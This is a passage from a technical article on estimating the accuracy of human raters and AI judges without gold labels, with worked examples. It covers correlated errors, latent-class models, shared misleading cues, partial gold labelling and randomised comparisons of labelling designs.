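| Third | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

A rule that assumed independence but used every program's true accuracy did no better than the model that estimated the accuracies. The further improvement therefore seems to come from accounting for the groups. On the second dataset, though, the best single program beat every combination.

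The groups also helped in choosing a small panel. Jaffe and colleagues picked five programs from five different groups, preferring those with the highest estimated accuracy, and took a simple vote. The error rates were 2.0%, 2.8% and 2.5%, compared with 2.3%, 4.1% and 2.9% when they picked the five programs with the highest estimated accuracy under the independent model. An organisation choosing AI judges could use the method in the same way, instead of guessing from brand names which judges are similar.

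### More than two classes

With more than two possible labels, a single covariance is not enough to describe how two raters' labels are related. Traganitis and Giannakis (2022), in *Identifying Dependent Annotators in Crowdsourcing*, replace it with a table of how often the two raters give each combination of labels. With three labels, the table has nine frequencies.

They arrange these tables into one large matrix, with a block for each pair of raters. Under the hidden-source model, the matrix has a simple structure except in the blocks that compare a rater with themselves. The algorithm separates those blocks, then groups the remaining columns by pattern. It treats pairs of raters with no items in common as missing data, so the method can be used on crowdsourcing platforms where each worker labels only some of the items.

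The analyst has to supply the number of groups, whereas Jaffe and colleagues estimate it. In simulations with 40 annotators in four groups of ten, the grouping became more accurate as the number of items rose towards 1,500. With few items, the grouping was poor, and labels based on it could be worse than those from a method that ignored groups.

The results on real data were mixed:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Dawid-Skene with groups |
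|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs, 39 people | 75.9% | 88.0% | 91.6% |
| Shuttle data, 15 algorithms | 98.8% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Forest cover, 15 algorithms | 75.0% | 48.5% | 74.1% |

The bird dataset has only 108 photographs, so the gain there is about four photographs. On the forest data, grouping recovered most of the accuracy that the Dawid-Skene model had lost, but it was still slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote. Traganitis and Giannakis report how many groups they used for each result but not how they chose that number. If they chose it by accuracy, an analyst without gold labels couldn't do the same. They also didn't check the groups against the annotators' true errors, which the DREAM study did.

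### Separating quality from shared biases

The hidden-source model puts each rater in a single group. But an AI judge's ratings may depend on several things at once, such as the true quality of an answer, its length and its formatting. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating quality and each shared bias as hidden factors that can affect any of the judges.

It starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix. An entry there shows whether two judges' scores are still related after taking all the other judges' scores into account. The method splits this matrix into two parts:

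inverse covariance = S − L.

S holds direct links between particular judges and is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. L is low-rank, meaning that a few sets of judge-specific numbers, one for each hidden factor, can reproduce it. An optimisation fits the two parts together, with penalties that favour few direct links and few factors. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) had used a similar split to find dependent sources of labels, but its only hidden factor was the true label.

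The simpler version, CARE-SVD, treats the strongest factor in L as quality, because quality should influence nearly every judge, while a bias should be weaker or affect only some of them. It weights each judge by how strongly that factor influences them.

Pairwise statistics can't fully separate several factors without further assumptions, because different mixtures of the factors can give the same L. CARE-Tensor gets around this by comparing judges three at a time. It uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them. If quality and one bias can each be high or low, an item is in one of four hidden states. For one judge from each group,

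average of (score_1 × score_2 × score_3) = Σ_states share × mean_1 × mean_2 × mean_3,

where the share is how common the state is and the means are the judges' average scores in that state. Under suitable conditions, only one set of shares and means fits all these triple products. The analyst still has to decide which two of the four states mean high quality, and by default the method again relies on the strongest factor in L.

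Zhao and colleagues tested both versions with 11 to 20 fairly small language models as judges. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD was closer to the human ratings than any of the four other methods they tried. Its average error was 12.75% lower than a majority vote's and 17.37% lower than a simple average's. The largest reduction, 26.8%, was over a majority vote on a dataset of chatbot answers. A simple average did much better than a majority vote on that dataset, and CARE-SVD's error was only about 9% lower than the simple average's.

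The six tasks with yes-or-no labels or pairwise choices show more variation:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better chatbot answer | 51.7% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| Toxic comments | 69.1% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Better answer, PKU data | 70.1% | 55.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Safer answer, PKU data | 69.8% | 54.8% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
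| Stanford preferences | 62.6% | 61.2% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Better summary | 60.0% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

One of the two versions did best on five of the six tasks, and CARE-Tensor's gain on summaries is large. But CARE-SVD did worse than a majority vote on three tasks, so an analyst who chose the wrong version could lose accuracy. These gains also don't come from votes alone, because Zhao and colleagues tuned the penalties by performance on a validation set with 15% of the data, and measuring performance requires reference labels.

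The factors can also help diagnose a judge's bias. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues took a panel of ten language models and two people and added two artificial judges, whose scores depended on an answer's length or on certain words. CARE-SVD found a second factor that strongly affected the length-based judge and one real model, Gemma-3-1B, but hardly affected the two people or most of the other models. This would give an analyst good reason to suspect that Gemma-3-1B rewards length.

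### When the strongest shared factor is a bias

The weakness of these methods is that they assume the strongest factor is quality. Parisi and colleagues analyzed the case where a "cartel" of raters follows its own target while the others follow the truth. If the target is unrelated to the truth and each splits the items in half, the strength of each group's factor is proportional to the sum of (2 × accuracy − 1)² over its members, where accuracy is how often a member matches the target (for the cartel) or the truth (for the others).

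Ten honest raters who are each right 70% of the time have a combined strength of 10 × 0.4², or 1.6. Three raters who follow a misleading cue 90% of the time have a combined strength of 3 × 0.8², or 1.92, so the cue is the strongest factor. Weights based on that factor would exclude the honest raters' votes and produce labels that are right half the time. A plain majority vote of all 13 raters would be right on about 84% of items.

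The three raters don't need to be malicious. They could be AI judges that consistently reward long answers while the others judge quality with a lot of noise. A consistent bias produces stronger covariances than noisy judgments of quality.

Zhao and colleagues simulated this problem with 36 judge scores per item, of which 24 responded only to a bias, nine only to quality and three to both. As the bias grew stronger, CARE-SVD's accuracy fell towards chance. CARE-Tensor stayed accurate, which shows that triple products contain enough information to separate the factors. However, the researchers gave it the correct division of the scores into three groups and used a small validation set to decide which states meant high quality.

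The usual rule did work on the real data with numerical ratings. When Zhao and colleagues tried each recovered factor as the measure of quality, the strongest one gave the lowest error on all six datasets, though on two of them it was the only factor the method could recover. CARE-SVD's 54.3% on the Stanford preferences could mean that the strongest factor there wasn't quality, or that the method's statistical assumptions fit those scores poorly.

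If a bias might dominate, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing the factor that best matches a small set of human ratings. They also suggest a method that needs no labels, which is to favor a factor that affects many judges about equally. This would reject a bias confined to a few judges, but could select one that affects most of the panel.

### Comparing observed and predicted agreement

Medical researchers have long used a simpler approach. They fit a model that assumes independence, calculate the correlation it implies for each pair's votes, and subtract this from the observed correlation. A large difference, or residual, suggests that the pair is dependent, and researchers usually then add a dependence term for that pair. *Bayesian Latent Class Models in Malaria Diagnosis* lists several versions of this check, including one that compares log odds ratios instead of correlations.

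The check often flags the wrong pair. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, of which only the first two were dependent, and only among people with the disease. They simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings and fitted the independent model to every dataset. They flagged a pair when the 95% interval for its residual excluded zero.

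| Datasets | Dependent pair flagged (tests 1 and 2) | Independent pair flagged (tests 3 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| 500 people | 7.2% | 46.6% |
| 5,000 people | 17.3% | 80.0% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 15.3% | 54.8% |
| Correlation of 0.9 | 9.2% | 74.3% |

The false alarm became more common with more data and with stronger dependence between the first two tests. Two other standard statistics for comparing observed and predicted agreement had the same problem. They flagged the right pair in 10.3% of datasets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in about half.

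This happens because the model adjusts its accuracy estimates to fit the pair that agrees most. In one setting, every test had 90% sensitivity and specificity. The dependent tests gave the same result for 87% of people, and the model predicted 86%. It fit that pair by overestimating the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 and underestimating the specificity of tests 3 and 4. It then predicted 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, which actually agreed 82% of the time. With 2,000 people, the check wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 99.9% of datasets and flagged the dependent pair in 0.1%.

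The check worked when the two independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. When tests 3 and 4 had 90% sensitivity and specificity and tests 1 and 2 had 60%, it flagged tests 1 and 2 every time and never flagged another pair. The best tests agreed most in that case, so the model fitted their agreement correctly and left the extra agreement between tests 1 and 2 unexplained. To be sure that this case applies, an analyst would need to know the tests' accuracies, which the model is usually meant to estimate.

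The residuals are a better guide to whether a panel contains any dependence. The check flagged at least one pair in 74.3% of the datasets, but about a quarter of the dependent panels still passed. Every simulated panel contained a real dependence, so the study doesn't show how often the check would flag a fully independent one.

A panel of only four tests is also a hard case. The covariance equality has much the same difficulty telling raters 1 and 2 from raters 3 and 4. A larger panel with mostly independent raters would give the model more pairs to compare, but Okkaoglu and colleagues did not test one.

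### Uneven dependence

All of these methods look for raters who are more similar to one another than the rest of the panel are. They are useful for finding near-copies, a cluster of workers who share a misreading, or a few judges that reward length. Some pairs of Kohli's nine AI judges were more similar than others, and a grouping method might pick out the most similar pairs. But it would measure their similarity only relative to the other judges, and even the least similar pair shared errors. A bias that affects every rater alike can be mistaken for accuracy.

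## Which shared errors cannot be seen without gold labels?

A bias that affects every rater equally can stay hidden however many items the raters label, as a small example shows.

### A cue that every rater follows

Suppose raters mark comments as abusive or harmless, and half of the comments are abusive. Every rater relies on the same cue, such as whether the comment contains a swear word. The cue points to the correct label for 90% of the comments in each class. Each rater reads the cue correctly 90% of the time, and the raters' misreadings are independent of each other.

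A rater is right if the cue is right and the rater reports it correctly, or if the cue is wrong and the rater misreports it. That happens on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of items. Two raters are both wrong on 1% of the items where the cue is right and on 81% of those where it is wrong, so their joint error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 9%. The phi between their errors is (0.09 − 0.0324) / 0.1476, or 0.39, which happens to be the mean phi of Kohli's nine AI judges.

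Now fit the Dawid-Skene model to the votes of nine such raters.

| | True value | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 82% | 90% |
| Joint error rate of a pair | 9% | 1% |
| Phi | 0.39 | 0 |
| Effective number of nine raters | 2.2 | 9 |
| Majority of nine right | 89.9% | 99.9% |

The model fits the votes perfectly. The raters make independent errors at a rate of 10%, but only when we score them against the cue.

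### Why more votes don't help

Let r be the probability that the cue matches the truth. For any particular set of votes on an item, let A be its probability when the cue points to "abusive" and H its probability when the cue points to "harmless". Then

P(votes | truly abusive) = r × A + (1 − r) × H

P(votes | truly harmless) = (1 − r) × A + r × H.

Half of the items belong to each class, so the overall probability of those votes is the average of the two lines, which is (A + H) / 2, and r cancels out. The probability of any set of votes therefore doesn't depend on r, and neither does the probability of a dataset of any size. A test of fit, a comparison of covariances or a search for groups can't estimate r, because each uses only the votes. An analyst who starts with a prior belief about r will have the same belief after seeing the votes.

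All the rows below produce identical votes:

| Cue matches truth | Accuracy of each rater | Phi | Effective number of nine raters | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 95% | 86% | 0.25 | 3.0 | 94.9% |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 | 2.2 | 89.9% |
| 80% | 74% | 0.53 | 1.7 | 79.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.64 | 1.5 | 50% |

The same argument holds for uneven splits and for more than two classes. Whenever the truth affects the votes only through a cue, the probability of the votes depends on how common each value of the cue is and how raters respond to it, but not on how well the cue tracks the truth.

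Spencer separates the error in a latent-class estimate into two parts. Statistical error is the gap between the estimate and the raters' error rate measured against the model's own classes, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Invalidity error is the gap between that measured rate and the raters' true error rate. In the example it is 10% minus 18%, or −8 percentage points, at every sample size. Uebersax's result applies here, so 90% is a valid upper bound on each rater's accuracy, but we can't tell from the votes how far below 90% the true accuracy is.

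Adding one rater who ignores the cue doesn't expose the problem either. Suppose this outsider is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the cue. The outsider matches the cue on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of items. The Dawid-Skene model still fits perfectly, but it estimates the outsider's accuracy at 74% and the others' at 90%, when the true figures are 80% and 82%. With two such outsiders, the model no longer fits, because the outsiders agree with each other more than it predicts. The methods for finding uneven dependence could then separate the outsiders from the rest, but the analyst would still need outside knowledge to decide which group follows the truth.

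### Cues in court and in the clinic

Spencer discusses a real case where the model's classes may not be the true ones, an analysis of 411 American burglary and car-theft trials from the 1950s. Researchers had both the judge's and the jury's verdict for each trial. A latent-class model estimated that juries acquitted 19.2% of guilty defendants and convicted 0.9% of innocent ones. For judges, the estimates were 1.2% and 0%, though the standard error of that 0% was 40 percentage points.

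The judge and jury hear the same evidence. If a witness lies convincingly, both may convict an innocent person, and the model will treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Spencer asks what the "true" class means when a defendant committed the crime but the evidence is too weak to prove it. Such a defendant is guilty in fact, but the correct legal verdict is not guilty. A model fitted to verdicts might separate strong cases from weak ones instead of guilty people from innocent ones. Spencer also shows that the general result doesn't establish even the direction in which the model misestimates the balance between wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions, which matters a great deal in law.

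Medical tests can share a cue for biological reasons. In *Latent Class Analysis*, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) studied tests for schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. They note that many people in affected regions carry antibodies from cured infections. If every test in a study detected antibodies, a latent-class model could fit very well and still divide people by whether they had *ever* been infected, rather than by whether they were currently infected.

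### Different kinds of dependence can fit the same votes

In the cue example, the model that assumes independence fits perfectly. An analyst who adds dependence to the model still has to choose its form, and different forms can fit the same votes but imply different accuracies.

Suppose three raters label 1,000 items. All three vote positive on 225 items, exactly two on 75, exactly one on 75 and none on 625. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the raters are equally accurate. Each of these explanations fits the counts exactly:

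| | Independent errors | Some positives are obvious | Visibility varies continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive items | 306 | 400 | 600 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Specificity | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi among positives | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

In the middle explanation, every rater recognises the same half of the positives, and each rater independently has a 50% chance of recognising each of the others. In the last, the probability of recognising a positive varies between items, following a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.25, so most positives are either very easy or very hard to recognise. The analyst can't tell from these votes whether raters miss a tenth of the positives or half of them.

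A fourth rater would distinguish these particular explanations, which predict two-against-two splits on 19, 75 and 54 items respectively. But in practice an analyst refits each model to the new votes, which can make its predictions match the data again.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed how general the problem is. One of the models in this debate is the random effect described earlier, where a hidden number makes an item easier or harder for everybody. Another is Albert and Dodd's finite mixture model, in which everyone judges some items correctly and errors on the rest are independent. If a share η of the positives is in the group that nobody gets wrong, and a rater recognises the others with probability w, the rater's sensitivity is

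η + (1 − η) × w.

The middle explanation in the table is a case of this model, with η and w both equal to 0.5.

Albert and Dodd found that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the frequency of positives. With few tests, comparing the models' likelihoods or using other checks of fit may not show which form is right. Koukounari and colleagues, summarising this line of research, report that the random-effect and mixture models are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. More tests and larger samples may make it easier. Few labelling projects have more than ten raters on every item, and Kohli's panel had nine.

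Albert and Dodd recommended that researchers report a range of estimates from several models. This is useful because a wide range shows that the answer depends on the assumptions. But a narrow range does not show that the estimates are accurate, because the models can all be wrong in the same direction. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, simulated data in which some people always tested correctly, and fitted four kinds of model. In large samples, all four tended to underestimate sensitivity and overestimate specificity. In the cue example, models that allow dependence but include independence as a special case can fit the votes perfectly by setting the dependence to zero. They can then agree on 90% accuracy when the true accuracy is 82%.

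### Adding gold labels for some of the items

Four years later, Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, proposed a compromise between labelling everything with a gold standard and using none. The researcher obtains gold labels for a subset of items and fits one model to all the data. The likelihood has two parts:

L = Π_gold items [f_y × P(votes | y)] × Π_other items [Σ_k f_k × P(votes | k)].

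Here f_k is the frequency of class k, and y is the gold label. For a gold item, the formula uses only the term for its known class. For any other item, it sums the terms for every possible class, as the Dawid-Skene model does. P(votes | k) can include any of the forms of dependence described earlier.

Albert and Dodd studied the method in theory and in simulations, then applied it to a study of how accurately readers diagnose stomach cancer from digital X-rays. They found that partial gold labels make it easier to choose between competing models. The National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* describes the result more strongly, saying that even a small percentage of gold labels makes the estimated error rates insensitive to how the model assumes errors are related.

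According to Koukounari and colleagues, the earlier simulations had six tests with the same sensitivity and specificity. They extended the approach to five tests with different accuracies and varied how common the disease was. The models fitted poorly when the disease was rare, and the researchers concluded that partial gold labels were necessary in that case to reduce bias. Rare classes are common in labelling too, for example when raters look for the few comments that contain threats.

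### What 200 gold labels reveal

In the earlier example, where all the raters follow a cue, suppose an expert who doesn't rely on that cue supplies gold labels for 200 randomly chosen items. Two raters will both be wrong on about 18 of them, while the fitted Dawid-Skene model predicts two. A gap that large is practically impossible by chance, so a small gold sample is enough to reject the model, even though it fitted the votes perfectly.

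Measuring the correlation takes more labels than detecting it. With 200 items, the standard error of phi for one pair is about 0.08, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.55. A weaker bias could also escape notice. If the cue matched the truth on 99% of items, a pair would average 3.6 joint errors in 200 items, too close to the predicted two to distinguish. Phi would be only 0.07, but that would still reduce nine raters to an effective number of about six.

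Merging the gold labels into an unsuitable model can waste them. Suppose five of these raters label 10,000 items, including the 200 gold ones, and the analyst fits the two-part likelihood to all the data but still assumes independence. The gold items alone fit best at 82% accuracy, and the other 9,800 at 90%. The combined estimate is about 89.8%, so the gold labels barely change it. The claim that a small percentage of gold labels is enough therefore fails when the model can't represent the dependence between the raters' errors.

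If the model includes the cue, with r unknown, the votes on all 10,000 items show how reliably each rater reports the cue, and the gold items show how often the cue is right, about 180 times in 200. Together they give each rater's accuracy as 82%, with a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.7 from the 200 gold items alone. This gain in precision depends on the analyst having guessed the right structure. It is safer to fit the model to the votes first and compare its predicted joint errors with those in the gold sample before combining the votes and gold labels.

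### When the gold items are not a random sample

Albert and Dodd considered choosing the gold items completely at random and choosing them with probabilities that depend on the test results. An organisation might prefer to send experts more of the items that raters disagree on, since those labels seem more doubtful.

The two-part likelihood can handle this if the choice of which items get gold labels depends only on the votes. The probability of selecting an item then doesn't depend on the unknown error rates, so it multiplies the likelihood by a constant and leaves the best estimates unchanged. A simple count of errors among the gold items does need to be corrected for how those items were chosen.

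For example, two of the cue-following raters agree on 82% of items and disagree on 18%. An analyst gets gold labels for 100 items of each kind. Both raters are wrong on about 11 of the items they agree on, and exactly one is wrong on each item they disagree on. Pooling all 200 items gives a joint error rate of 5.5%, an error rate of 30.5% for each rater, and a phi of −0.18. Weighting the two kinds by how common they are gives a joint error rate of 0.82 × 11%, or 9%, an error rate of 18% for each rater, and the correct phi of 0.39.

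*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes the same kind of correction in medicine, where doctors often perform the definitive test on only some patients. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same result on the test under study, those who get the definitive test are chosen at random. When several tests are under study, researchers need to know exactly how and why patients were selected for the definitive test.

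Weighting becomes unstable if experts check very few of the items the raters agreed on. Suppose they check 180 disagreements but only 20 agreements, and we expect about two of the agreements to be wrong. The weighted phi is 0.21 if they find one error among the agreements and 0.53 if they find four.

Accepting every agreed item without checking it hides the shared errors again. In the example, each cue-following rater would appear to be 91% accurate, with no joint errors and a phi of −0.10. Medical researchers call one version of this practice discrepant analysis. They accept the result when a new test and an imperfect reference agree, and use another test to settle disagreements. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, note that critics consider the method inherently biased and that the US Food and Drug Administration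 calls it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. However, Subtil and colleagues found that in some situations it was the best of the simple methods they compared for estimating a test's accuracy.

The hardest case to correct is when the choice of gold items depends on something that is related to the truth but isn't in the votes. Lu, Dendukuri and colleagues include this among the causes of verification bias, the distortion from an unrepresentative gold sample, in *A Bayesian approach to simultaneously adjusting for verification and reference standard bias*. Experts might label only the comments they find clear, and the cue might be right on 98% of those. The 200 gold items would then contain about five joint errors instead of 18, and phi would appear to be 0.12. Weighting by the votes wouldn't fix this, since clear and unclear comments can receive the same votes.

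### Learning where a whole crowd goes wrong

The 200 random gold labels show that the cue misleads raters on about a tenth of the items, but not which ones. The analyst can correct the estimated accuracy and phi, but the combined labels stay about 90% accurate. Improving them requires a way to recognise the items on which the cue fails.

Suppose software can identify the 12% of comments that are sarcastic or quote someone else. The cue is wrong on three quarters of these comments but on only about 1% of the others. The 200 gold items would include about 24 sarcastic or quoting comments, and the majority vote would be wrong on about 18 of them. An analyst who noticed this could reverse the majority's label on every such comment and raise the accuracy from 90% to 96%.

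In *Identifying and Accounting for Task-Dependent Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Kamar, Kapoor and Horvitz (2015) built models that learn such patterns. They used data from Galaxy Zoo 2, a project in which volunteers sort pictures of galaxies. The data included 2.5 million votes by 46,000 people on whether each of 91,000 objects was smooth, disk-shaped or an artefact such as an image fault. On 23% of the objects, the majority of 20 volunteers disagreed with the reference label.

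For each object, the researchers also had 52 measurements that software had extracted from the image, such as the galaxy's size. Their model lets the volunteers' error table change with these measurements. For an object of true class c with measurements x, the probabilities of the three possible votes are

softmax(x × Ω_c + ε_c).

The softmax function turns any set of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The values in ε_c describe the crowd's usual votes on objects of class c, and those in Ω_c describe how each measurement shifts those votes. For instance, if volunteers tend to misclassify small smooth galaxies, the values for size in Ω_c will reflect that.

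This table applies to the whole crowd, which matters because most volunteers labelled only a few objects. In the samples of 1,000 objects, volunteers averaged 3.5 votes each, far too few to estimate a personal error table or a phi for any pair. The fullest version of the model mixes the shared table with a personal one, and gives more weight to the personal table for people who cast many votes.

Kamar and colleagues split each sample in half, gave the models reference labels for some or all of the first half, and measured accuracy on the second. In one run with 1,000 objects and reference labels for the whole first half, the majority vote was right 76% of the time and the fullest model 94%. The model corrected three quarters of the majority vote's mistakes and introduced only one new mistake.

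The Dawid-Skene model and several other simpler models that ignored the measurements became less accurate when the number of votes per object rose above three. A shared bias can cause this, because additional votes increase a model's confidence in what the crowd perceives, whether or not the crowd is right. The models that used the measurements improved with more votes.

The 18-point gain is probably easier to get here than elsewhere. Galaxy Zoo experts had found that three of the 52 measurements were linked to the volunteers' biases, and had used those three to design a correction procedure that produces reference classifications. If the reference labels came from that procedure, the model mainly had to relearn a known formula from measurements that included the formula's inputs. In a new labelling task, the data may not include the feature that misleads the raters. The gain also required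 reference labels for 500 of the 1,000 objects, a much larger share than most projects can label.

Kamar and colleagues found that the effect of gold labels depended on the share of items that had them, and was similar across dataset sizes. For example, the 200 gold labels hardly moved the estimate for 10,000 items because the unlabelled items outweighed them. The researchers suggest giving gold labels more weight when they are scarce. An analyst could do this in the two-part likelihood by counting each gold-labelled item several times, but the usual confidence intervals would then be too narrow.

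They also tested whether a model could choose which objects experts should label. In samples of 100 objects, having experts label the object the model was least sure about improved accuracy faster than choosing objects at random. A more elaborate rule, which picked the object whose label was expected to reduce uncertainty most across all objects, did no better.

Choosing the items a model is most uncertain about works well for improving labels, but it is a poor way to find errors that all raters share. When all the raters follow a misleading cue, their votes are often unanimous and the model is confident, so this method is unlikely to select those items. An organisation that uses a model to choose items for expert review therefore also needs experts to label a separate random sample.

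## Can these methods show that a decorrelating design worked?

A randomised comparison scored against good gold labels can show that a decorrelating design worked. A latent-class model or an expert panel that follows the pipeline's own guideline can't reliably show this, because either can make a successful redesign appear to have made things worse. Most published experiments on labelling designs measured accuracy or agreement instead of error correlation, although the published figures for two of them allow a rough estimate of the correlation.

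### A randomised comparison

Suppose an organisation wants to know whether new instructions make its workers' errors more independent. Comparing last year's labels with this year's would mix up the effect of the instructions with changes in the workforce and the items. A fair test has five steps:

1. Assign raters at random to the old pipeline or the new one.
2. Give both groups the same random sample of items, mixed into their normal work.
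3. Have experts label those items without seeing any votes or knowing about the two pipelines.
4. Calculate the error rates, joint error rate, phi and majority-vote accuracy for each pipeline.
5. Bootstrap the differences between the pipelines, keeping all the votes on an item together.

If the new design lets raters talk to each other or see each other's votes, the organisation should randomise whole groups instead of individuals. Each person should normally work under only one design, because people can't easily forget the old instructions, but the same AI models can be used under both, since nothing carries over between calls.

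### Why a lower phi is not enough

A redesign usually changes how often raters err as well as how their errors coincide. Suppose 2.2% of items mislead every rater, and each rater also slips independently on 8% of the other items. Each rater then has a 10% error rate, and phi is 0.2. The table shows what happens if the redesign changes only the independent slips.

| | Slips | Error rate | Joint error rate | Phi | Majority of three wrong |
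|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old design | 8% | 10.0% | 2.8% | 0.20 | 4.0% |
| More careful raters | 4% | 6.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 | 2.6% |
| Less careful raters | 20% | 21.7% | 6.1% | 0.08 | 12.3% |

An analyst who looked only at phi would choose the less careful raters, even though they triple the majority's error rate. Phi falls because the independent slips outnumber the shared errors, which are as common as before. The share of items that every rater gets wrong is also worth reporting, because with a panel of nine it would stay at about 2.2% in all three rows.

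Phi and accuracy don't always improve together on a real panel either. When Kohli removed one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the panel of nine, the effective number of raters fell by 0.04, but the majority vote became 1.3 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 0.1 to 2.6). An organisation that wants accurate labels should therefore judge a redesign by majority-vote accuracy, and use phi and the joint error rate to understand why it changed.

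The same table shows why raters must not recognise the gold items. If they take more care on items that look like tests, they will make fewer slips on those items but not on others, and the measured phi will no longer describe their ordinary work. Using gold items for training is worse, because raters who have received feedback on a misleading item will know its answer. Their shared error then disappears from the gold sample but may remain on every similar item outside it.

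### How many gold items does the comparison need?

Suppose each pipeline has one pair of raters with 10% error rates, and the redesign lowers phi from 0.2 to 0.1. The pairs label separate samples of items. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of gold items for each pipeline must be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v_old + v_new) / (phi_old − phi_new)²,

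where v is the average of d² from the earlier standard-error calculation for a single pair. It is 1.98 when phi is 0.2 and 1.60 when phi is 0.1, so n = 7.85 × 3.58 / 0.01, or about 2,800. Even with that many items, the comparison comes down to about 78 joint errors against 53.

This calculation covers only the two pairs being compared. If raters vary, two pairs from the *same* pipeline may have quite different correlations. In Kohli's panel, phi had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pairs, so two random pairs would typically differ by about 0.12, which is more than the effect the test is meant to detect. With that much variation, an organisation would need roughly 20 separate pairs for each design, even with unlimited gold labels. Running the same AI judges under both designs largely avoids this problem.

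Several changes to the test save gold labels:

| Test | Gold items in total |
|---|---|
| One pair per pipeline, separate items | 5,600 |
| One pair per pipeline, same items | 1,800–2,800 |
| One pair per pipeline, separate items, gold almost only where the pair agrees | 3,400 |
| Nine raters per pipeline, separate items | 600–3,100 |

Running both pipelines on the same items halves the number of gold labels needed, because each label can be used to score both. The number falls further if the pipelines tend to fail on the same items. For example, if the redesign fixes half of the items that used to mislead every rater, about 1,800 gold items are enough.

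On a yes-or-no question, gold labels are also more useful for items on which two raters agree than for items on which they disagree. When they disagree, exactly one is wrong, so the votes already show how often that happens. Gold labels are needed mainly to find the items on which the raters agree but are both wrong. If each pair votes on tens of thousands of items, about 1,700 gold labels per pipeline are enough, nearly all of them for items on which the pair agrees. The analyst then has to reweight the results, as with any gold sample chosen using the votes. Experts should still label some disagreements to check that the two raters have similar error rates.

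How far a larger panel reduces the number of gold items needed depends on why the errors coincide. If difficulty varies smoothly between items (following a beta distribution), nine raters reduce the number from 2,800 per pipeline to about 300. If the correlation comes entirely from a few items that mislead everyone, it falls only to about 1,500. Nine raters form 36 pairs, but all nine fail on the same misleading items, and adding raters doesn't add more of those items to the sample.

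Detecting a change in the combined label's error rate can take far more items. If each pipeline has three raters, and the redesign halves the share of misleading items while each rater's total error rate stays at 10%, the majority's error rate falls only from 4.0% to 3.4%. If each pipeline labels a separate sample, detecting this drop would take about 15,700 gold items per pipeline.

But if both pipelines label the same items, experts need to label only the items where the two final labels differ. When the final labels match, both are right or both are wrong, so the item adds nothing to the difference in accuracy. In this example, the pipelines would label about 11,000 items and the experts about 550 of them. These few expert labels can show which pipeline is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is or what phi is.

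Random errors in the gold labels make a difference in correlation harder to detect but don't reverse it. If the gold labels are wrong on 5% of items, independently of the raters, true phis of 0.2 and 0.1 appear as 0.40 and 0.33. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.075, so the test needs more items.

### How a latent-class comparison reverses the verdict

An organisation without gold labels might fit the Dawid-Skene model to the votes from each pipeline and pick the pipeline whose raters look more accurate. Suppose three raters in the old pipeline follow the hidden cue described earlier. The cue is right on 90% of items and each rater reads it correctly 90% of the time, so each rater is 82% accurate. In the new pipeline the raters are also 82% accurate, but their errors are independent.

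| | Old pipeline | New pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each rater | 82% | 82% |
| Phi | 0.39 | 0 |
| True accuracy of the majority vote | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Agreement between two raters | 82% | 70% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate for each rater | 90% | 82% |
| Dawid-Skene estimate for the majority vote | 97.2% | 91.4% |

The redesign removes almost a third of the wrong labels, but the model's estimates imply that it triples them. The model fits the votes perfectly in both pipelines, so a test of fit can't detect the error. Its estimates for the new pipeline are correct, but it greatly underestimates the number of wrong labels in the old one because it treats agreement about the cue as accuracy.

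The same mistake can make a harmful redesign look like an improvement. If an organisation gave all the independent raters a simple but misleading rule of thumb, their agreement would rise from 70% to 82% and the model's estimate of their accuracy would rise from 82% to 90%, even though their labels got worse.

Analysing both pipelines' votes together helps only partly. If both groups label the same items, the votes of any two old raters have a covariance of 0.16, and those of every other pair have a covariance of about 0.10. The higher covariance suggests that the old raters share errors, but exactly the same pattern of votes would be expected if the old raters made independent errors and were 90% accurate, while the new ones were 76% accurate and shared errors with a phi of 0.2.

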